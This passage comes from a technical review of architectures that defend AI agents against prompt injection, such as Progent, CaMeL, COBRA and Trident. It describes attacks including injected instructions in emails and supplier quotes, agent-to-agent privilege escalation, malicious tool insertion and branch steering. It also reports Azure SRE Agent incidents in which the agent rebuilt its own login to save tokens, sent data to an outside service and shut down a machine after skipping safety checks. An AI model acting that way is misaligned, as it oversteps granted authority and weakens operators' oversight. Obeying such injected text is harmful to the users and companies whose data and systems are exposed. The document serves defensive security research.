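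Uppala's filter is a proxy between the agent and its tools. Every tool has a tag, such as "payments", and every agent has a signed token with its role. When the agent requests the list of tools, the proxy returns only those whose tags match the role. The proxy checks again when the agent calls a tool, because injected text could name one that was never on the list. The median delay was about 1.5 milliseconds on a single test machine.

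A filter can't make the model choose well among the remaining tools. With the filter on, Llama declined 29% of impossible requests and otherwise called a tool that could not do the job. The proxy also can't help if the agent passes the task to another agent with broader permissions, a case Uppala lists as outside the study's scope.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. On an Android phone, for example, an app without permission to read the user's location might get the location through the settings app, which has that permission. The operating system would allow this because it checks only the settings app's permission.

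An agent that obeys an injected instruction is a confused deputy, because it uses its access to the company's systems on behalf of an attacker who has none. One agent can also confuse another, as Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated with a simulated home in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. The user installs a web browser that comes with a search agent from an unknown developer. The search agent has no access to the door, but it can message other agents, including one that controls the locks. It asks that agent to unlock the front door, and the agent does. Malicious text in a search result could make a benign search agent send the same message. The attack worked in several widely used frameworks for running groups of agents.

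Hiding the unlocking tool from the search agent makes no difference, because the lock agent is the one that calls it. To stop the attack, the software has to check where the request came from as well as which agent is carrying it out. Companies face the same problem when employees with different rights share one agent, because the least trusted of them may be able to use the rights of the most trusted.

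### The action-selector

One way to prevent injected text from steering an agent is to keep the agent from seeing it. In the action-selector, the strictest of six designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the model turns a request into one or more actions from a fixed list and receives nothing back from them. A customer-service agent might have three actions: fetch a link to the customer's last order, point the customer to the password settings, or point the customer to the payment settings. Ordinary software carries out the chosen actions and shows the customer the result.

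The model never reads instructions that an attacker has hidden in an order record. The customer can still type malicious instructions, but these can trigger only actions on the list. The designers can make the actions more flexible by leaving blanks for the model to fill in, as in a prepared database query, but they then have to restrict what may go in them.

An action-selector can't respond to the results of its actions, so it can't try a second supplier when the first is out of stock, or read two offers and pick the better one. It would suit the part of a purchasing system that answers "where is my order?", but not the part that compares offers, which needs a model that reads what suppliers write.

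### Policies checked before each call

Progent, Shi and colleagues' system, lets the agent read results and keep planning, but software checks every tool call against a policy before the call runs. A policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments, such as "allow Slack messages to this recipient". A call runs only if an allowing rule matches and no forbidding rule does.

Writing a policy for every request by hand would be impractical, so a language model drafts one from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. Suppose the user asks the agent to do the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The agent finds that it needs to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules that allow reading email, looking up the account and posting to Slack. Someone has to approve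 this change because it gives the agent new permissions. Once the agent finds the account name, the model limits Slack messages to that account. This change takes effect immediately because it only removes permissions.

One of the recent emails instructs the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the agent tries to do so, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows sending email, and returns an error message so the agent can continue with the summary. The email might also lead the model that drafts the policy to add such a rule. But a separate program, an SMT solver, compares the old and new policies logically and classifies the addition as an expansion.

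Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning that it allows nothing the old one did not, and an expansion otherwise. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only stay the same or shrink, whatever either model writes. This guarantee still depends on the approver making good decisions.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on two sets of simulated tasks:

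| | Attack success on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Opening policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the opening policy and every expansion | 0% |

On the other benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9% with automatic approval, and the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Automatic approval was supposed to represent a careless user. It removes the guarantee, so the 1.0% and 3.9% reflect how well GPT-4o wrote policies. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a human reviewer would have few decisions to make. The reviewer's perfect score is less informative, because someone reviewing policies for an experiment is probably paying more attention than an employee busy with other work.

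Progent checks each call separately, so it could miss the attack on the front door if the lock agent's policy allowed it to unlock doors. Ji and colleagues designed SEAgent, which checks the whole path leading to a call. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to every program and no program can change it. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive the operation is and whether its output is trustworthy. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of which agent called which tool or messaged which other agent, and checks it for forbidden patterns.

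One SEAgent rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive change if the path to it began with a tool that returns unvetted outside content. This rule would apply to the smart-home attack, where the path ran from a search result through the search agent and the lock agent to the door. SEAgent stopped every attack in the tests while completing about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. However, Ji and colleagues wrote the rules with those types of attack in mind. SEAgent also allows any call that matches no rule, whereas Progent blocks such calls.

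The same rule would stop a purchasing agent from reading a supplier's website and then placing an order. An administrator could have SEAgent ask the user in such cases, and the user could then permit the pattern permanently. If this happened often, employees would be writing much of a policy that was supposed to be mandatory.

### Meta's Rule of Two

It takes detailed knowledge of a company's tools to write rules like these. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for people designing an agent. Until software can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

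- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

The rule adapts Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers harm that involves no data theft, such as deleting files. An agent that needs all three properties has to either start a new session with an empty context or work under supervision, usually with a person approving its actions.

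The purchasing agent described earlier has all three. The company could have a person approve each offer, deny the agent access to the budgets, or show it messages only from trusted senders. Approval takes time, and an agent without the budget may negotiate badly. Restricting senders helps least here, because even a trusted supplier gains from learning the budget.

Meta's rule allows an agent to change configuration during a session if the change breaks the chain of attack. For example, an agent could browse the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening internal files. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, that a user may approve a harmful action without looking, and that the rule is poorly suited to background work where no person is available. Meta recommends it as a supplement to least privilege.

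### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, so it has access to the systems that customers depend on. In August 2026, after a year in production, Microsoft explained in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* why it had rebuilt the agent's defences. Four incidents had prompted the redesign, none of which involved an attacker:

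- When the agent's short-lived access token for GitHub expired, it read the source code of its own harness, reconstructed the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens for later use.
- The agent needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for images, so it sent the test image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- It found a customer's password or key in a code repository, quoted it in its report and stored it in its memory with a note never to use it.
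- It had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. When the logging service failed after the third, it recalled a similar case that had been safe and shut the machine down anyway.

Microsoft at first kept the harness, the tools, the credentials and the code that the model wrote on one machine. The agent could read the software that was supposed to restrict it, and could have modified it or switched it off. The prompt told the agent not to send data to outside services, but the network let a screenshot through. Microsoft then kept the planning and the harness in a trusted runtime and moved the tools and the model's code into a small virtual machine for each agent. The agent can install packages and run any code inside its virtual machine, but it can't edit the rules about tools, credentials and destinations, which are stored outside. The network blocks every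 destination that the rules don't permit. Microsoft's security documentation also describes separate services for credentials and outgoing traffic, and a new process for each tool call.

The virtual machine solved only part of the credentials problem. Tools need to log in to services such as GitHub, and every script and software package running in the machine could use a standing credential stored there. An allowlist of destinations gives little protection, because the agent has to reach GitHub, and a thief could use a stolen GitHub credential there.

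Microsoft therefore gives the tools a handle, which a proxy outside the virtual machine exchanges for a real, short-lived credential. The Deno sandbox does much the same with its placeholders, but each of Microsoft's handles works only once, for a single tool call, destination and operation. If the agent gets a handle to push code to one repository, an attacker can't use it on another, though someone who controls the agent could still push bad code to the first.

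Microsoft removed reusable credentials from the place where the model's code runs, but an agent can still have standing authority. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, every agent has its own identity with either a read-only or a privileged set of roles, and a read-only agent can request temporary elevation through a user's rights. An agent with the privileged roles keeps those roles between tasks.

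To prevent a confused deputy, Microsoft sets up the agent's environment according to the role of the user making the request. The role determines which tools the agent has, which memories it can read or change and which credentials the proxy will attach, all before the model starts to reason. The environment can reduce the user's authority, but the agent can never add to it. Without the limits on memory, an employee with few rights could teach the agent a habit that later affects an administrator's session.

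Better credentials wouldn't have stopped the agent from shutting down the virtual machine, because it was authorised to do so. For now, the agent may read without asking, must get a person's approval for changes and can't delete anything. Microsoft finds this safe but too blunt, because restarting a spare test machine and restarting a critical server need the same approval. It is building a separate guard that checks the operation, the target and the evidence behind the decision, which Microsoft calls the least settled part of the design. It is still piloting the remedy for the memorised credential, a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them.

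Microsoft published no attack success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the redesign helped. It disclosed two gaps that it had since closed. The agent could carry out a blocked action through another route that skipped the checks, and an MCP server that Microsoft had approved could later expand what its tools did.

### Harmful combinations and untrustworthy tools

A series of individually permitted actions can still cause harm. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which covers 116 papers, treats this as one of the main differences between attacks on agents and attacks on chatbots. Tools that are harmless separately can leak data together, as with the lethal trifecta, so OpenAI's guide advises companies to test tools in combination as well as individually.

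The number of possible combinations of calls grows quickly, and a check that examines each call separately can't detect their combined effect. Lee and Lee admit that their design has this weakness and suspect that it matters more than any other threat they list, because planning agents work by breaking a goal into permitted steps. SEAgent's path rules catch only the combinations that somebody thought to forbid.

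The tools themselves may also be untrustworthy. An agent chooses tools by reading descriptions written by their makers. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025) showed that a malicious tool can exploit this by claiming to help with a popular one, for instance by preparing its input. The agent then calls the malicious tool just before or after the popular one, so the malicious tool can collect the data passing through (harvesting) or alter it (polluting). Corrupted search results, for example, could change the agent's conclusions and what it tells the user.

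Li and colleagues built a scanner that generates such malicious tools automatically and tried it on 66 real tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two frameworks for building agents. At least 75% of the tools were vulnerable to having a malicious tool inserted alongside them. Harvesting worked against 72% of those and polluting against 68%, or roughly half of all 66 in each case. The attacks still worked when Li and colleagues added existing defences, including one that removes unnecessary tools. That defence probably failed because the malicious tool's description makes it look necessary.

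Li and colleagues supplied the malicious tools themselves, so their results don't show how many are in circulation. But the results weaken some of the reassuring findings above. Uppala's zeros depend on the assumption that nobody has tampered with the tool registry, and Ji and colleagues assume that the tools come from a trusted supplier. A company can come closer to meeting those assumptions by keeping an inventory of approved tools, with a named owner for each. It also has to review a tool again when its description or abilities change, because a malicious tool can load its description from the attacker's server after the company has installed it.

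Whoever sets permissions also has to foresee what the task will require. In the Progent example, the to-do list that legitimately expanded the agent's powers arrived in an email, as did the attack, so whoever approves the expansion has to tell the two apart. Most of Progent's failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have distinguished them without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

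Even a perfect policy leaves the agent some choice, which an attacker can try to influence. Shi and colleagues say Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as tricking an agent into favouring the attacker's product over other valid options. If a purchasing agent may buy from any of five approved suppliers, one of them could hide text in its offer to persuade the agent to accept a worse price. The policy would allow the order because the agent would be using a permitted tool with permitted arguments and valid credentials.

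## Fixing the plan before reading untrusted content

Hidden text in a supplier's offer can sway the purchasing agent because the same model reads the offers and chooses between them. A stricter approach is to fix which actions will run before the model reads anything an outsider wrote. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base all six of their designs on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that could harm the system or its surroundings. The principle also covers what the agent writes, since a reply can leak data through a link or carry instructions into later work.

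Dongol (2026) proved a form of this principle in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* and checked the proof by computer. In one example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number and then reads the email, which tells it to fetch a web address containing that number. If the surrounding software withdraws the fetching tool when the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores it, the injected call fails. If the software withdraws the tool only after the agent has read the email, the agent can still leak what it remembers from earlier sessions, even if it has not yet looked up the account number.

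The theorem holds for any plan, provided that each injection triggers a single call and that the secrets the model sees don't affect when it obeys. It covers only leaks, not other kinds of damage. Another limitation is that the software can't withdraw the sending tool if Alice wants the agent to answer the email.

### Control flow and data flow

In most office tasks, as in answering the email, the agent has to act after it reads. Several designs therefore leave the tools in place and protect the decision to use them. They rely on a distinction between control flow and data flow. Control flow is which actions run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is which values those actions and conditions receive. An attacker who controls an agent's control flow can make it send an email nobody wanted, while one who controls only its data flow can change the wording of an email it was already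 going to send.

In plan-then-execute, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls from the user's request alone. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. The model still reads the calendar entries when it writes the email, so text hidden in an entry can change the message but can't add a third call or change the address.

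The map-reduce pattern gives each file to a separate model with no harmful tools. Each model returns a restricted answer, such as whether the file is an invoice, and a second stage combines the answers. An attacker can write a malicious file that gets marked as an invoice, but could get the same result by writing a real invoice. The malicious file can't affect how the agent judges the other files.

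Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as "supplier address". The privileged model can use a name in a tool call without seeing the value, which the software fills in when the call runs. An attacker can still change the stored value through the untrusted text.

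Code-then-execute takes this further by having the privileged model write a whole program, with loops and conditions. An attacker can't add code to the program, but can falsify a value that a condition tests and so choose which existing branch runs.

Context minimisation guards against malicious instructions in a user's request, whether the user wrote them or pasted in an attacker's text. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. The software then deletes the request from the context, and the model writes its reply from the query results. The customer can still influence which query runs, and the pattern doesn't protect against instructions hidden in the results.

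### A purchase through a dual LLM

Suppose an employee tells the purchasing agent to order 50 chairs from whichever of three approved suppliers quotes the lowest price. In a dual-LLM design, the purchase could run as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the request and the company's own supplier list. It plans to fetch three quotes, get a unit price from each, compare the prices and order from the cheapest supplier.
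2. Ordinary software fetches the quotes and stores them where the privileged model can't read them.
3. The quarantined model receives one quote at a time, with a question about the unit price that it must answer with a number.
4. The software picks the lowest number and places the order, using the supplier's details from the company's records.

The first supplier has hidden an instruction in its quote telling the agent to email the company's budget to the supplier's sales team. The quarantined model may well follow it, but it has no email tool and no access to the budget. If it copies the instruction into its answer, the software rejects the answer because it isn't a number. The privileged model never receives the instruction, so the attack fails.

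The second supplier quotes €80 for a chair that it will invoice at €120. The quarantined model extracts the quoted price, the software finds that €80 is the lowest, and the order goes out, with every action following the plan. The supplier could also have hidden an instruction to report €80 whatever the visible price, but lying in the quote works just as well. In Dongol's formal model of a dual LLM, an injection can only corrupt an answer, but that is enough to win the order here. To catch the false price, the company needs something from outside the quote, such as an agreed price list or a maximum price written into the order.

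### CaMeL and its successors

Google DeepMind's CaMeL combines the dual LLM with code-then-execute. The privileged model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A program called an interpreter runs the plan, calls the tools and stores the quarantined model's answers as variables. An injection can change the value of a variable but can't add a step.

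CaMeL also protects data flow. Its interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, then checks the tags against a policy before each tool call. This is a form of information-flow control. One policy lets the agent change a password only if the new password came from a trusted source. A similar policy could stop the purchasing agent from paying into a bank account named in a quote. It couldn't treat prices the same way, because the agent gets its prices from the quotes.

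CaMeL makes agents less useful. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as booking travel and handling email. Without a defence, the agent completed 61.9% of the tasks, and 41.5% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.9% of the tasks. Hu and colleagues had cut the number of planning retries to save money, which may have lowered the completion rate, but CaMeL's developers had also reported only about 35%.

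CaMeL reduces task success less with stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran it with five models on a benchmark of industrial tasks. Task success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Software can also inspect the whole plan before any of it runs. CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about the whole plan, such as that the agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, translates the plan into a diagram of its possible states, and a program called a model checker searches for any path that breaks such a rule. If it finds one, the planner gets a description of the path and tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans in a test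 where a simplified CaMeL caught one, but Nikolaou and colleagues had chosen rules that CaMeL wasn't designed to express. Some facts, such as who can read a shared file, are known only when the plan runs, so CaMeLoT leaves checks that depend on them to CaMeL.

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when one agent instructs another. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The coordinator got the records from a database agent and used a notification agent to send the message. All three ran CaMeL, with no data-flow policies. One record contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The instruction never reached the coordinator's planner or the database agent's planner, but the coordinator's program pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification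 agent treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user, and its planner added the email to its plan.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every agent in the chain has to run the modified interpreter, which a company can arrange for its own agents.

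### Agents that operate a screen

Some agents use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. Fixing their plans in advance is harder, because the planner doesn't know what the screen will show. Policies for them are also harder to write. A tool called "send payment" has an obvious meaning, but a click at certain coordinates might open a preview or send a payment, depending on the page.

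*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this setting. In the resulting system, CaMeL-NOVA, the planner writes a program with a branch for each situation it predicts, such as a login page or a cookie banner. The program queries a quarantined vision model about the screen, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Roughly half the steps in a plan were fallbacks that never ran.

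They tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the defence, the protected agent completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five. That is better than one might expect from a planner that never sees the screen, but a user with only one attempt would lose most of the agent's usefulness.

Attackers can also exploit these branches. In branch steering, an attacker falsifies what the agent sees to push it down a dangerous branch of its approved plan. For example, a plan for a shopping site may include a branch for closing a cookie banner. An attacker buys an advertisement that looks like one, and the agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure and using a second model to check the first model's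 observations, but attacks got past both checks.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with STEER-Bench, a set of 101 tasks that range from bank transfers to adjusting medication doses. The study ran 74 attack configurations against both a standard agent and CaMeL-NOVA. The attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against the standard agent and 87.8% against CaMeL-NOVA, so fixing the plan made almost no difference. However, CaMeL-NOVA leaves out CaMeL's data-flow policies because they are hard to write for clicks. The result therefore applies to control-flow protection alone, and doesn't show how well CaMeL would resist these attacks with suitable policies on ordinary tools.

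### COBRA's limits on each branch

Zingrillo and colleagues' own defence, COBRA, sets limits for each branch before the agent sees any untrusted content. The limits cover which sites the agent may contact, which operations it may perform there and which values it may send. A proxy outside the model checks every MCP tool call and the web request each click produces, without trying to work out what the click means. If a branch permits a payment of $40, the proxy blocks a request to pay $80. The permissions expire when the agent leaves the branch.

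COBRA cut attack success on STEER-Bench to 0% and kept 97% of benign utility. When the researchers switched off the protection that each attack was meant to test, 87.4% of the attacks succeeded, so the 0% result isn't due to weak attacks. But the researchers designed the benchmark and the defence together. COBRA also depends on a model to translate the user's request into limits. In a check of 30 cases, the model got 28 right, set limits that were too strict in one, and set limits that were too loose in the other.

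Before a task begins, COBRA needs at least a list of the sites that the task requires. With only that list, it can block requests to other sites but can't distinguish between operations on a permitted site. On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, this version blocked all five attacks that sent requests to another site, but all 14 that misused the permitted site succeeded. COBRA blocked all 19 when it also had a description of each site's operations, which the user has to approve. Few websites publish such descriptions. Zingrillo and colleagues built a tool that drafts them by exploring a site, and its drafts covered every necessary operation in 18 of 25 web tasks.

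The important values must also come from a trusted source. If the user tells COBRA to send an order to the saved delivery address, COBRA asks the user for the address, because an attacker could have changed the saved one. COBRA completed ten of 11 such tasks when a simulated user gave it the missing value. When the user told it to rely on the saved record, it completed none and stopped safely each time.

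Finally, the plan has to cover in advance the situations the agent will meet. Using Claude Sonnet 5 both to plan and to look at the screen, COBRA completed 38.8% of 361 desktop tasks, while a standard agent using the same model completed 51.0%.

COBRA can't check a value that never appears in a request, however much information it has. Some online shops send only an item number at checkout, so the agent has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement or a review could show a false one. The supplier's lie about the chairs could therefore work here too.

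### Checking a value against a second source

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes SA-CUA, a system that aims to solve the problem of false values without asking the user each time. The planner sees only the parts of the screen that the site's operator controls. To use a value from a hidden part, the agent has to confirm it with an independent source that the attacker can't influence. For example, an email address might have to match one in the user's contact book. This check stops an attacker from substituting a lookalike address, which a restriction on the type of answer would allow.

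The table shows results with a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, as the planner. Each attack presented a harmful step as necessary for the task and counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs.

| | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | OSWorld tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agent | 46.2% | 95.4% | 58.3% |
| Foerster and colleagues' design | 0% | 18.5% | 8.3% |
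| SA-CUA | 0% | 86.2% | 30.6% |

SA-CUA keeps most of the agent's usefulness on the tasks that contain attacks, but only about half on the 36 ordinary tasks. Many ordinary tasks depend on information that has no second source. Seip and colleagues give the example of finding and buying a laptop that meets some condition, when only the seller's own listing shows whether it does. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the planner, SA-CUA also used 7.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill for) as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times with caching. SA-CUA doesn't protect confidentiality, so the agent could still post private information in public.

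An alternative is to rely on a stronger model. Seip and colleagues ran ten hard attacks against Claude with Anthropic's default safeguards. Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed all ten tasks. Sonnet 5 fell for two, both emails from a lookalike sender. Opus 5 was therefore more useful than any of the architectures, but with only ten attacks, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence.

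### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

All these designs work poorly when the agent has to read something before it can know its next step. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of an employee whose manager, Jane, has forwarded a caterer's email containing an invoice and a few requests. The employee tells the agent to take care of them. If the agent fixes its plan before reading the email, an attacker who has altered the email can't redirect the payment, but the agent can't do the job either, because it has to read the email to learn what the job is. An instruction to do everything requested in Jane's email is even harder to handle. No policy can always separate what the user meant from what an attacker added.

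Even tasks that look predictable can need a new plan. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that an outdated interface or a missing software package can break a fixed plan even without an attacker. They report that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or policy. Agents with fixed plans may therefore look more useful on AgentDojo than they would be in practice.

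CaMeL asks the user to approve an action that depends on untrusted text. This brings back the approval fatigue that Anthropic saw in Claude Code, and attackers can try to deceive the user. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that nobody has a principled account of which tasks that involve such actions can be made secure, and calls this the deepest open problem in the area.

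In 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubted that general-purpose agents could offer reliable safety guarantees. They thought better detection would help but would still rely on rules of thumb that a new attack could break. They therefore asked what useful agents we can build if we stop expecting them to do arbitrary tasks, and proposed design patterns that deliberately give up some of an agent's abilities.

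### Designs that let the agent replan

Newer designs let a little information from untrusted text reach the planner. In Hu and colleagues' Twin Agent, one model reads the untrusted text and sends short hints to a second model, which has the tools. The first model can see what the second has done so far, so each hint only has to supply what is missing for the next step.

Hu and colleagues tested this on 232 software bugs, with attacks hidden in the bug reports. An unprotected agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs, but 97.0% of attacks succeeded. A strict dual design, which passed nothing from the report to the model with the tools, stopped every attack but fixed no bugs. Twin Agent, with hints of up to 100 characters, fixed 62.5% of the bugs, and none of the attacks succeeded. Hu and colleagues then built a stronger attack, which made the first model copy a hint written to fool the second. It succeeded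 in 11 of the 232 cases, or 4.7%.

None of those 11 attacks worked again when the researchers reran each case five times, so luck seems to have played a part. But an attacker can file many bug reports to get more attempts. Twin Agent's security depends on a detector that screens the hints and on the observation that short injections rarely work on strong models. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this security is not formally guaranteed.

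*Trident* offers a proven limit on an attacker's influence. It uses three models: a planner that never sees untrusted text, a reader with no tools, and a third model that writes the policy from trusted inputs alone. The planner can ask the reader only questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. Ordinary software counts the bits in each answer against a budget *β*. It counts signals that an attacker could trigger, such as a refused call, against a second budget *σ*. The paper proves that, with the trusted inputs and the models' randomness held fixed, an attacker can choose between at most 2^(*β* + *σ*) observable courses of action. For budgets of eight and two bits, the limit is 1,024. By comparison, a 100-character hint of ordinary keyboard characters can take about 10^198 forms.

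Even a limited set of outcomes can include harmful ones. Seip and colleagues argue that a single bit can be enough to send an agent down a bad branch. Trident therefore also checks every call against a fixed policy written by an administrator. In the caterer example, this policy allows payments of up to $5,000 to any of three vendors on file. If the planner is told that the email contains an invoice, it can activate a prepared rule that permits one payment, to an account taken from the company's own records. The email can influence which of the three vendors is paid, but it can't add another vendor. It can also set the amount, up to the cap, because no trusted record shows what the catering cost. The employee can lower the cap by naming a maximum in the request.

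*Kaer* (2026) extends replanning to groups of agents. When a step fails, the planner receives the reason in a form meant to carry no injected instructions. The software accepts a repaired plan only if it still satisfies every policy or the user authorises an exception.

On a new benchmark of 45 tasks that require reading untrusted data, Trident completed 54–74% under attack, depending on the model. On average it completed more than CaMeL, Progent or the other defences tested, and no tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the actions Trident referred to them. This partly answers Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, since the guarantee holds however badly the models behave and the agent can still change its plan. But an administrator first has to write the policy and the prepared rules for each kind of work, so the agent can adapt only within tasks that somebody foresaw.

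## Limiting what data the agent can reach and pass on

A fixed plan determines which actions an agent takes, but not what information it sends out when it takes them. If a purchasing agent's approved plan ends with an email to a supplier, the agent can still include the company's budget in that email, either because of hidden text in a price quote or by mistake. The company can prevent this by not giving the agent access to the budget. If the agent needs the budget to do its job, the company has to control where the figures go after the agent reads them.

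### Access limits

Read-only access stops an agent from changing records, but it doesn't stop leaks, because the agent can send data out in the address of a web page it requests. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats every web request as data leaving the company. It cites a group of OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but communicated by writing to a public wiki.

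Least privilege also limits what an agent can read, but the permissions have to change with the task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 on the code-hosting site GitLab. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs no other access to the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. Clearing the agent's context and working out the permissions afresh is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. If the agent keeps its context, the software has to set the new permissions while that context contains text that an outsider may have written.

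The placeholders that the Deno sandbox uses for keys can also stand in for other data that an agent has to move without reading. A payroll agent could pass "account of employee 14" to the payment tool, and the software would fill in the account number. But if the agent can also pass the placeholder to an email tool, the software may fill in the account number there too.

An agent that serves several customers can have a separate context and memory for each. Instructions from one customer then can't extract another's data, because that data is never in the same context. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that tasks sharing one model can still have different identities and permissions.

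All of these limits control whether the agent gets the data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls access control a "gate" because it only allows or denies access. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that writes a report from approved records, has another agent review it and sends it to a client. Permission to read the records doesn't include permission to upload them to an outside processing service, show them to the reviewer or send them to the client.

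Controlling what the agent sends doesn't solve the problem either, because whether a request is safe depends on what the agent has read. Fetching a public web page is usually harmless, but not if the address contains a confidential figure. A fixed allowlist has to either permit the site in both cases or block it in both.

### Labels and the two rules

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them through the computation and checks them before each action. Its two main rules cover secrecy and trustworthiness. *SPA* (2026) traces the first to the Bell–LaPadula model and the second to Biba's, both from the 1970s.

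Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the mathematics for agents. The labels have an order, in which ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that ℓ₂ is at least as restrictive as ℓ₁. Any two labels also have a join, ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, which is the least restrictive label that still respects both. If the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* gets the label ℓ_*x* ⊔ ℓ_*y*. The join works differently for different kinds of label:

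| What the label records | More restrictive means | Join of two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Public or secret | Secret | Secret if either is secret |
| Who may read the data | Fewer readers | Readers on both lists (intersection) |
| Trusted or untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted if either is untrusted |
| Who may have written the data | More possible writers | Writers on either list (union) |

Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against two rules:

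1. A sensitive action may run only if the decision to take it came from trusted data alone.
2. Data may leave only if every recipient may read it.

Suppose Ana and Ben may read the budget, while Ana, Ben and the supplier may read the supplier's catalogue. The purchasing agent reads both and drafts an email. The draft's permitted readers are {Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ana, Ben, supplier} = {Ana, Ben}. The agent can send the draft to Ben, but the software blocks any attempt to send it to the supplier. It does so even if the draft never mentions the budget, because it checks the list of permitted readers, not the wording. If the agent had written the draft from the catalogue alone, the software would have let it send the draft to the supplier.

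The second rule also catches honest mistakes. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't yet allowed to see them. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read any reply it writes, so it can't send a reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could send him the reply.

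Neither rule is enough alone. Under the second, hidden text from a supplier could still make the agent place a bad order, because no data would go to anyone who shouldn't have it. Requiring both rules for every message gives the strongest protection but blocks a lot of ordinary work.

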